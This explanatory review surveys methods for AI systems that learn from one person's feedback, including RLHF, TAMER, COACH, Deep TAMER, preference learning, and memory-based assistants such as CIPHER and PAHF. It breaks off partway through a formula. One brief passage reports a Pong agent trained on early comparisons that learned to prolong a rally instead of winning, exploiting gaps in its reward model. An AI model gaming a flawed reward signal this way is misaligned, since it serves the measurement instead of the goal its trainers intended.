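# AI that learns from one person's feedback over time: whether it can be built, and by what designs

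## What it means for an AI to learn from one person

An AI system learns from one person when its interactions with that person change how it later behaves towards them. Human assistants routinely learn this way. After an employer has struck the same sentence out of a few letters, the assistant stops writing it. Most AI systems in use in 2026 do this only in part. The large language models behind chat assistants, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, get nearly all their abilities before release, from huge collections of text and from the judgements of people their users will never meet. Some products now keep notes about their users, but the underlying model usually stays the same. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which aims to change this, describes the experience a model gathers in use as "simply discarded".

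### Policies, weights and context

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally as the probability of choosing each action in each situation. For a program playing a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the reply.

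A *reward* is a number that scores an action, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good email, so people have to supply the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. A trainer can watch the system at work and rate each decision, or pick the better of two pieces of behaviour.

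In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and two things determine what it does. Its *weights* are the numbers inside the network, often many billions, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Its *context* is the text the model reads before it replies, and it affects the reply without changing the weights. This text includes the request, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software adds.

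A model can hold the same fact in its weights or in its context. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared the two. It trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asked questions without restating the facts, so anything the model had learned from the training had to be in its weights. For comparison, it gave the original model the relevant fact in the prompt. Anyone can delete a fact from the context, but the model has to reread it every time, and the context has limited room. A fact trained into the weights doesn't need to be restated, but it is much harder to remove.

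*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to adjust its weights for a particular use. A company that fine-tuned a whole model for every user would have to store a full copy for each one. An *adapter* needs less storage because it is a small set of extra weights, which engineers train for one user or purpose while the main model stays fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) predicts that adapters will make it practical to store and switch between personal versions for millions of users.

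*Online learning* means updating a system after each interaction or small batch of interactions, while it is in use. For example, the software in *CLaaS* (2026) trains on an agent's work as it comes in and loads the new weights straight into the running server. But researchers use the term somewhat loosely. In each round of the "online" loop in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, the developers collect records of use, train on them elsewhere and release the improved model.

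### How RLHF turns many people into one score

Human feedback already shapes commercial chat assistants through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a request and a reply and predicts, as a single number, how much a person will like the reply. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on the reward model.

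OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects those choices to the reward model's numbers. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B has the score $r_B$, then the probability that a person prefers A is

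$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If the gap is 0, each option is equally likely to be chosen. The higher-scored option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

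Gârbacea gives an example in which 60 of 100 annotators prefer direct replies and 40 prefer replies with careful caveats. The formula gives a 60% probability of preferring the direct reply when its score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A language model trained against these scores gets higher scores for being direct, whoever is asking, so it drifts towards replies that 40 of the 100 annotators voted against.

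The same 0.41 would result if each of the 100 annotators chose the direct reply six times in ten, because the pooled score reflects the proportion of choices but not who made them. Gârbacea goes further and claims that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems too strong, since unanimity produces a large gap between the two replies' scores and an even split produces none. But a gap of zero could mean that nobody has a preference or that two groups have strong, opposite preferences, and a system serving one member of one group has to distinguish these cases.

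The practical harm from pooling people's feedback is harder to estimate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though the developers had screened them and given them the same written instructions. That figure does not separate differences of taste from carelessness or close calls. Pooling is also appropriate wherever people want the same thing, such as an email that states the correct meeting time.

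Still, standard RLHF does very little to fit a model to any one person. The InstructGPT team took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Contractors judged the replies to customers' prompts, and the team acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the customer had meant. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI models supply some of the comparisons, but the method still combines many judges' preferences into one score. It is also slow. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for human preference data, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and training takes further time.

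### Four tests

"Learns from one person" can cover almost anything from a saved setting to a private model, so it helps to have a stricter meaning. A system learns from one person, in the sense that matters here, if it passes four tests:

1. The change persists after the session ends.
2. The change is specific to that person and leaves the system's behaviour towards everyone else alone.
3. The change happens during use, as a result of what the person says and does in the ordinary run of things, without a separate set-up and without waiting for the next release.
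4. The change carries over to new cases, which the person has never corrected.

What an AI learns from a person can persist without being permanent. One of OpenAI's aims for ChatGPT's memory is to keep it current. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date the day after the party.

Standard RLHF meets two of the four criteria, since what the model learns persists and carries over to new cases. It fails the other two because everyone gets the same model and the learning happens before release. Three more familiar kinds of system also fail or pass only narrowly.

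A standing instruction is text that a user writes once and the software adds to the context of every conversation. ChatGPT's custom instructions are an example, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Such an instruction persists, belongs to one person, and applies to new cases as far as the model can interpret it. But it fails the third test, because the user has done most of the learning by noticing the pattern in their own wishes and putting it into words. If those wishes change, the instruction stays the same until the user rewrites it.

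A film recommender passes all four tests within its narrow task, which is ordering the items in a catalogue. It keeps a record of what a viewer has watched, adjusts that viewer's list as the viewing goes on, and ranks films the viewer has never seen. However, it cannot act on a remark like "nothing gloomy on weeknights" unless an engineer has anticipated it. The tests establish whether a system learns from a person, but a system that passes them may still be able to learn very little.

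A chatbot that adapts only within one conversation is in some ways the opposite case. A user who asks for shorter answers gets them immediately, on any subject, because the request stays in the context and affects every later reply. This is called *in-context learning*. The gain is lost as soon as the feedback leaves the context, so the long answers return when the user opens a new conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) takes this loss as the starting point for its method. ChatGPT's temporary chats behave this way by design, since they neither create nor update memories.

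Training on users' chats can also look like personal learning. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to train its models unless the user has turned off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". What a model learns this way may last for years, but it reaches all users alike, so it fails on specificity.

### Twenty email drafts a day

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that drafts their email. The worker wants short, informal emails to colleagues and formal ones to clients, and corrects about twenty drafts a day. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) compares two personal agents that can already access their users' email and calendars.

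A user's feedback comes in two forms. *Explicit feedback* is a rating, choice or correction that the user gives on purpose, such as telling the assistant to drop the greeting. *Implicit feedback* is what a system infers from the user's behaviour, such as deleting the greeting without comment or sending a draft unchanged. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user but is easier to misread, since the user may have sent the draft unchanged because it was good or because they were in a hurry.

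Even when a correction is clear, how widely it applies may not be. Suppose the user cuts "I hope this message finds you well" from a note to a colleague. The cut might apply only to this note, to all mail to this colleague, to mail to all colleagues, or to all mail. If the assistant applies it to all mail, it will drop the line from letters to clients, where the user may want it, but if it applies the cut only to this note, it learns nothing it can use again. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as half of the whole problem, because one remark from a user may call for several changes, each under different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change.

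If the assistant in this example passed the four tests, then a month later it might draft a short, informal note to a newly hired colleague it had never written to, and a formal first letter to a new client. It would do this without the user having written any rules, and other customers would get the same drafts as before.

Developers can try to build such an assistant in five main ways. They can start with a system that knows nothing of the task and have one person train it by rating what it does. They can leave a finished language model fixed and give it a *memory store*, which holds notes about the user that the software adds to the context when they are relevant. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, has frozen weights and learns from feedback after each task. Developers can also retrain the weights for each user, usually with an adapter. They can use data from many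 people to teach a model to adapt quickly to a new person, for instance by summarizing each person's tastes in a short list of numbers called a *user vector*. Or they can have the system treat the user's goal as unknown and ask about it when the answer would change what it does.

These designs differ on three questions. The first is how much one person's feedback can teach. Twenty corrections a day add up to about four hundred in a working month, while InstructGPT's reward model was trained on tens of thousands of prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists scarce data among the practical limits of training a model for each user, along with computing cost and the risk of fitting one person's past habits too closely. The second question is whether the system stays stable as it keeps learning, or loses older skills as it takes on new ones.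 The third is whether a user's approval teaches the right behaviour at all. The office worker may approve every brisk, confident draft because it reads well, while clients find the letters curt. The assistant gets its feedback only from the office worker, so it doesn't learn how the clients reacted.

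## Teaching a task from scratch with one human trainer

One person can teach a program a narrow task just by rating what it does, and researchers have had good evidence of this since the late 2000s. The program, or *agent*, starts with no information about which actions are good and gets no score from the game it plays, so it can learn which actions are good only from the trainer's feedback.

Researchers had clicker-trained robotic and simulated dogs by 2002, but had not measured the results against an explicit standard. Knox and Stone (2008) did so with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *TAMER*, they reported an agent for the puzzle game Tetris that cleared more than 50 lines by its third game. They gave a fuller account in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

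### How TAMER works

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat each press as a reward and try to maximize the total over the whole game. That is hard when a reward arrives late, because the agent has to work out which of many earlier moves earned it. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already connects moves to their later effects. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land over a gap knows it will cause trouble later and can disapprove at once. TAMER therefore treats each press as a judgment of what the agent has just done, with the consequences already taken into account.

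This makes teaching a prediction problem. Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent keeps an estimate of it, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, and repeats three steps:

1. If the trainer has pressed a key since the last action, compare the press with the predicted feedback and adjust the estimate to reduce the error.
2. Predict the trainer's feedback for every action available now.
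3. Take the action with the highest prediction.

If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves its estimate unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. The trainer's disapproval, rather than random exploration, leads the agent to try other moves. Each press against a bad move lowers that move's predicted feedback until another move's is higher.

In Tetris the agent places less than one piece a second, so it is easy to tell which placement a press refers to. Mountain Car is harder. In this standard test problem, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and it chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer's finger moves, the car has made several more choices. Knox and Stone's solution was to divide the credit for a press among recent actions, giving each the probability that the trainer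 was responding to it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here action $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and $f$ describes how long people take to react. The shares add up to one. Knox and Stone set $f$ to zero below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that nobody responds faster. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

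Suppose the trainer presses "approve" just as an action ends. The window for assigning credit is 0.4 seconds long, so a 0.15-second action that lies wholly inside it gets 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, of the credit.

| Seconds before the press | Direction of the car's push | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.45 | right | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | right | 0.375 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | left | 0.25 |
| 0.15 to 0 | left | 0 |

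For simplicity, suppose the estimate has one weight per direction, 0.30 for right and 0.32 for left, so the agent currently ranks left higher. The predicted feedback for this mix of actions is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.305. The press counts as 1, so the error is 0.695. Each weight then changes by the error multiplied by that direction's share of the credit and a step size of 0.1. The weight for right rises to 0.352 and the weight for left to 0.337, so the agent now ranks right higher.

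The press also slightly strengthened "left", which the trainer may not have wanted. Such mistakes should matter less over many presses if the assumed delays are about right. In the real agent, the predictions depended on the car's position and speed, so a press mainly affected what the car did in similar situations. Knox and Stone also used much smaller steps.

### What the first trainers achieved

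Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game of the run used for the results. One of the better conventional learning programs needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. TAMER's advantage was speed, however, and other methods cleared far more lines with more practice, including one that reached 586,103 after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

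Another nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, these agents learned faster at first than a standard reinforcement learner, but those with the five weakest trainers did somewhat worse than the better-tuned version of that learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

The trainers were real people, which makes the result more convincing than one from programmed feedback. But the experimenters had told them all to aim for a high score, so the experiments showed that one person can give enough feedback to teach a task and didn't test whether agents would adapt to different people's tastes. The method doesn't rule that out, since the trainer's feedback alone determines what the agent aims for. The agents also learned in dedicated teaching sessions, whereas an email assistant would have to learn while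 its user was busy with something else.

### Why praise depends on the learner

The Tetris trainers in Knox and Stone (2009) could press a key several times for stronger feedback. Their instructions, included in the paper's online supplement, suggested rewarding a move heavily when the agent finally made it after a long wait. A trainer who follows this advice may praise a move heavily when it is new and much less once it is routine. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers' standards would rise in this way and chose a learning method that could follow a changing target, but they had not tested the idea.

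In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people praised or criticized the same action depending on how the learner had behaved before. Online participants were asked to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were actually fixed in advance. For two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The first step of that route got an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from people who had seen an acceptable one and −10.8 from people who had seen a good one.

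MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected if it also chooses this action by following $\pi$. Suppose a good move is worth 10 and a bad one 0. If the learner makes the good move half the time, its average result is 5, so the good move has an advantage of 10 − 5 = 5. If it makes the good move nine times in ten, the advantage is only 1, and once it always makes the good move, the advantage is zero. The formula therefore predicts that praise will fade as the learner improves.

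The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When the dog repeats its usual acceptable route, the step has an advantage of about zero, yet participants rated it clearly negative. Perhaps they expected improvement by the third round.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy directly and doesn't predict feedback at all. After feedback $f$ on an action, the policy's weights $\theta$ change by

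$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by the action's current probability compensates for the fact that rare actions get fewer chances to earn feedback. Weak praise still pushes in the right direction, just not as far.

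Under TAMER, weak praise can discourage the behavior it was meant to reward. The agent's estimate of the trainer's reward doesn't change when the trainer presses nothing, but a small reward after a series of large ones lowers it, because the agent had predicted more. Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward, and the trainer gives it 1 for staying still. If the update corrects a third of the error, the prediction for staying still falls to about 3.7, and the agent starts moving forward even though it was just praised for staying still.

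MacGlashan and colleagues reliably produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two objects, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them and failed on the two that the trainer had to build up from simpler parts. This was more a demonstration than a controlled comparison, because one of the researchers did the training, using techniques suited to COACH, and the team had designed the robot's visual features around the two objects.

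### The convergence results

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical claim that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the method converges on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if the trainer instead gives an immediate reward for each step, or a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched what the trainer had in mind.

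For both of these, Shah and colleagues found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores *discounting*, which means giving later rewards less weight. In their example, one path gives a reward of about 4 at once and about 14 in total, and another gives about 10 at once. If a reward one step later keeps more than 60% of its value, the first path is better, and otherwise the second is. COACH treats later rewards as if they keep all their value, so it may choose the first path when the second is better. The modified version, E-COACH, shrinks its updates as an episode goes on, and they proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. However, it may converge on a policy that is only locally best, and the proof requires perfectly consistent feedback.

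Shah and colleagues also compared methods on a ten-by-ten grid, using programmed feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, did well with every kind of feedback. TAMER had some difficulty with advantage feedback and did badly with immediate rewards, as expected of an agent that looks only one step ahead. Its failure on immediate rewards may matter little in practice, because Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that human trainers don't typically give that kind of feedback.

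The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still uses COACH's main idea, that human feedback differs in kind from an ordinary reward because the feedback depends on how competent the learner already is.

### Deep TAMER and fifteen minutes of bowling

The first TAMER agents used a simple weighted sum of features that their designers had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from the images on a screen. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, which has a maximum score of 270. Conventional deep reinforcement learning had scored only 35 to 70 points, even after days of training.

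Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many for the agent to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. The team therefore used images from random play to train part of the network to compress the screens into 100 numbers before the human training began. Only the remaining, much smaller part had to learn from the trainer. The agent also stored every piece of feedback and reused it, training on stored feedback every 10 time steps, while new feedback came about every 25.

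Each of the nine participants played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals. The agent could move up, move down, bowl or do nothing. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester by the end of the session. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three at least matched theirs. Nine people also used the original TAMER on the same screens for the same length of time, and their agents learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues attributed this to its simple weighted sum.

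The agents could beat their trainers because judging a bowl is easier than bowling well. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

The timing of feedback mattered here too. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before pressing a key, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit evenly over a window reaching back 4 seconds. When another eight people trained agents using a delay curve from the 2009 TAMER work, which gives more credit to recent actions, the agents did worse. So the right window depends on the task and on what trainers wait to see. The study had only nine trainers and one game, too few to show how often a designer would need to find a new window.

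### Teaching a backflip

Rating actions as they happen takes the trainer's steady attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early form of RLHF that requires much less effort from the trainer.

The best-known example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Three processes run at the same time. The robot practises in a simulator, trying to collect reward from a reward model. The software picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model updates to fit all the choices so far. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, scores each clip by adding up the predicted rewards for its moments, and allows a 10% chance that the person answers at random. To make good use of the person's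 time, the software trains several reward models and asks about clips on which their predictions differ.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip. The robot needed much more practice than that, about 70 hours according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. The simulator ran much faster than real time, but a physical robot would have needed almost three days of continuous jumping. Warnell and colleagues point out that this approach takes around 10 million time steps of simulated practice, compared with a few thousand steps of real play for Deep TAMER.

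The feedback also had to continue while the robot was learning. In tests where a program made the choices instead of a person, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. An agent trained this way on the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had never received comparisons of play like this, so its scores for such play were unreliable.

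The backflip is a single demonstration, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. When DeepMind (2017) announced the work, it emphasized teaching by people with no technical experience, but the evidence for that comes mostly from other tasks, where contractors compared clips after reading a short description. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as comparisons generated by a program, and in one case they worked better.

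Later work has used this kind of teaching for more ambitious tasks. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports teaching Hopper a double backflip with 300 human comparisons. Its reward model takes a whole sequence of movements as input. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of clips, which produced 1,032 preferences and another double backflip in 34 minutes.

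Two recent studies bear more directly on learning from an individual. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of a simulated arm, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person. These agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to movements with similar scores. Because trainers' standards shift over time, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares ratings only within a short stretch of time. It then combines several people's reward models to cancel out individual differences. That makes sense for a shared task, but those differences are much of what a personal assistant should learn.

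### Why an email assistant is harder to teach this way

The agents in these experiments had few actions to choose from. Deep TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback for all four bowling actions before picking one, but no program can do this for every possible email. Rejecting a draft email is also much less informative than rejecting one of four actions, because almost every other email is still possible. But an office worker can give a reason that a key press can't convey, such as "too stiff for a colleague", and some methods for retraining language models learn from such remarks.

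Starting from scratch makes this worse, because a system that couldn't yet write would produce drafts too garbled to be worth rating. Developers who applied preference learning to language therefore began with a model that could already write. Even so, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* reports that simple tasks, such as continuing a text in a given style, took 5,000 human labels, and summarizing took 60,000. At twenty corrections a day, the office worker would need 250 working days to supply 5,000 labels.

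Trainers could also see the results of what they were judging. In Bowling the pins fell within seconds, but a client may take a week to answer a curt letter or may never mention it. A longer window for assigning credit wouldn't solve this, because a window covering a working week would spread the blame for one annoyed reply over about a hundred drafts. Knox and Stone recognized the problem in 2009 and left tasks with hidden or delayed results for future work.

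Finally, each agent had one fixed goal, but the office worker's wishes vary with the recipient and may be different next month. TAMER can follow a change of mind if the trainer keeps pressing keys, but new feedback can disturb what the agent learned earlier, as it did with the ball and the cylinder. Without a game score, a researcher would also have to rely largely on the office worker's opinion to tell whether the assistant had improved, and that opinion is also what trained it.

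## Keeping the model fixed and storing what the user says

A language model that can already write an email only has to learn the details specific to its user, such as which colleagues want a greeting and how formal to be with clients. Developers can leave the model's weights unchanged and keep these details as notes in a memory store.

One advantage of this design is speed. Trainers in the TAMER and COACH experiments taught through repeated key presses, whereas one written correction can change the next draft. If the office worker types "no greeting for colleagues", the software saves the sentence and the model can follow it a minute later, without a training run.

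Users can also check notes more easily than anything else a system learns about them. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) proposes storing a written summary of each user's preferences, which the user can read, edit and control. Nobody can read or edit the numbers in an adapter or a user vector in this way. A written summary also saves the user from starting again when the company replaces the model, because any capable model can read it, whereas the numbers work only with the model that produced them.

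Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that cost and safety also favour notes. Fine-tuning a large model for each of millions of users would be very expensive. Further training can also invalidate the safety tests that developers ran before release. With notes, every user gets the same tested weights, although the notes still affect what the model writes.

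### From a correction to a note and back

Suppose the office worker cuts "I hope this message finds you well" from a draft to a colleague. A memory system handles the cut in four steps:

1. *Writing.* The software shows a language model the draft and the edited version, and asks what preference would explain the difference. The model might answer "no pleasantries in emails to colleagues", and the software saves this as a note.
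2. *Retrieving.* A week later, the worker asks for an email to a different colleague. The software converts the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and looks for notes with similar embeddings.
3. *Applying.* The software puts the note into the context, and the model writes a draft without the pleasantry.
4. *Revising.* The worker adds a warm opening because this colleague has just joined. The software finds the closest existing note and has the model rewrite it as "no pleasantries in emails to colleagues, except the first email to someone new".

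An assistant that does all this well passes the four tests for learning from one person. But each step can fail on its own. The first note may be too broad, the search may miss it, the model may fail to apply it, or an outdated version may remain after the revision.

### Learning from edits

Gao and colleagues built an early system of this kind, CIPHER, which learns only from the edits a user makes anyway. It stores each inferred preference with an embedding of the text the user was working on. For a new task, it fetches the preferences from either the most similar past task or the five most similar. If there are several preferences, the language model merges them.

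When the user makes a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the model to explain it. When the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the preference it just used, because that preference evidently worked. Prompting the model to explain a tiny or missing edit would wrongly suggest that the user had no preferences.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 emails, using GPT-4 both as the assistant and as a simulated user with different preferences for each of four kinds of email. For instance, messages to friends had to be informal, and reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The assistant wasn't told which kind it was writing. The researchers counted the tokens, or pieces of words, that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

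| Method | Tokens edited over 200 emails |
|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 |
| One general preference, updated every round | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits copied into the context | 30,949 to 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version | 8,391 |
| True preferences supplied to the assistant | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 73% on the first task and by just under a third on the second, summarizing documents. On the second task, using a single general preference increased total editing from 48,269 tokens with no learning to 57,915. The office worker would see the same effect if the assistant wrote to clients in the style it had learned from notes to colleagues.

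The descriptions were rough. For emails, the version of CIPHER with the fewest edits produced a description that was closest to the correct preference, out of four, only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Perhaps the preferences overlapped enough that a wrong description still helped.

Evidence from real people is thin and covers only the summaries. Seven people whom the researchers knew compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73.3% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on copied edits. Another three people edited summaries to fit preferences that the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the assistant was given the true preference. None of these people taught CIPHER their own tastes over time.

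### Asking first and correcting afterwards

CIPHER learns only after it has produced something. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system from researchers at Meta, Princeton and Duke that also asks the user questions beforehand. PAHF works in a three-step loop.

When a user tells a household robot, "Bring my favourite drink," PAHF first searches its notes about that user. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks which drink the user prefers and saves the answer. It then acts on what it has retrieved or just learned. If it brings the wrong drink, the user can object, and PAHF revises its notes accordingly. A language model filters out remarks such as "thank you" that contain nothing worth saving. If a new note closely resembles an old one, the model merges them. Otherwise, PAHF adds the new note separately.

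Questions and corrections deal with different mistakes. A question helps when the agent detects that it lacks information. But if the notes contain "likes Coke" and the user has since switched to Sprite, the agent has no reason to ask, so the user needs to correct it.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users on two sets of tasks. In the household tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects. The users' preferences were deliberately unusual and depended on circumstances, so a user might want black coffee normally but herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, 20 users wanted the agent to choose one of three products or none. A product was acceptable only if the user accepted every feature, and the wrong options typically combined attractive features with one the user would not accept.

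Each test had four phases. In Phase 1 the agent started with no notes and learned from feedback. Phase 2 tested it on new tasks without feedback. In Phase 3 the users' preferences changed without warning, and the agent learned from feedback again. Phase 4 tested it on the new preferences without feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly in Phases 2 and 4.

| Agent | Household, Phase 2 | Household, Phase 4 | Shopping, Phase 2 | Shopping, Phase 4 |
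|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, after the preferences changed, an agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7%, nine points below an agent with no memory. It rarely asked because its notes left no apparent ambiguity. Out-of-date notes don't always do this much damage. In shopping, the same kind of agent scored twice as high as the one with no memory.

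Most of the improvement in the final scores came from corrections. Adding questions raised the household score by only half a point, which is within the margin of error, and the shopping score by 3.4 points. The main benefit of asking questions came in Phase 1, where it prevented many of the first mistakes. Users may care more about avoiding those mistakes than about the final score.

Liang and colleagues also proved a result about why an agent needs both. Suppose the user gives $T$ tasks and changes preferences at most $K$ times. On a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks the agent can tell that it lacks information, and it asks up to $k$ questions about each, every one with $m$ equally informative answers. If the agent also fixes its notes after the first mistake following each change, the expected number of mistakes is

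$$O\left(K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most some constant times". The first term counts one mistake for each change of preference. The second covers the unclear tasks, where each question divides the remaining chance of error by $m$. Without corrections, the agent may never discover that a preference has changed, and its mistakes grow in proportion to $T$. Without questions, they grow in proportion to $\gamma T$.

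Suppose the office worker has a month of 400 drafts, with two changes of preference and 100 unclear cases. Asking three yes-or-no questions about each unclear case would leave 100/8, or 12.5, expected mistakes, plus two for the changes, ignoring the constant. But that means 300 questions a month, or fifteen every working day, which few people would put up with. There is separate theory on how to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

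The proof also assumes that one correction reveals exactly what the user wants and that the agent then updates its notes perfectly. An edited email reveals less, because it doesn't show where else the change applies. In the experiments, PAHF still failed about three in ten household tasks after repeated rounds of feedback.

### Counting instead of describing

Written notes tend to be vague about when they apply. "Don't interrupt me while I'm working" could rule out a useful reminder at the start of the day, or it could apply only when the user is absorbed in a task. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EOPA, a system that uses tallies instead of such notes to decide when an assistant should speak up without being asked.

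EOPA divides the day into half-hour intervals and also tracks how long the user has been doing the current activity. For each combination, it counts how often feedback favoured speaking ($N_{\text{speak}}$) and how often it favoured silence ($N_{\text{silent}}$). It then estimates the probability that speaking is appropriate as

$$p = \frac{N_{\text{speak}} + \kappa\, p_u}{N_{\text{speak}} + N_{\text{silent}} + \kappa}$$

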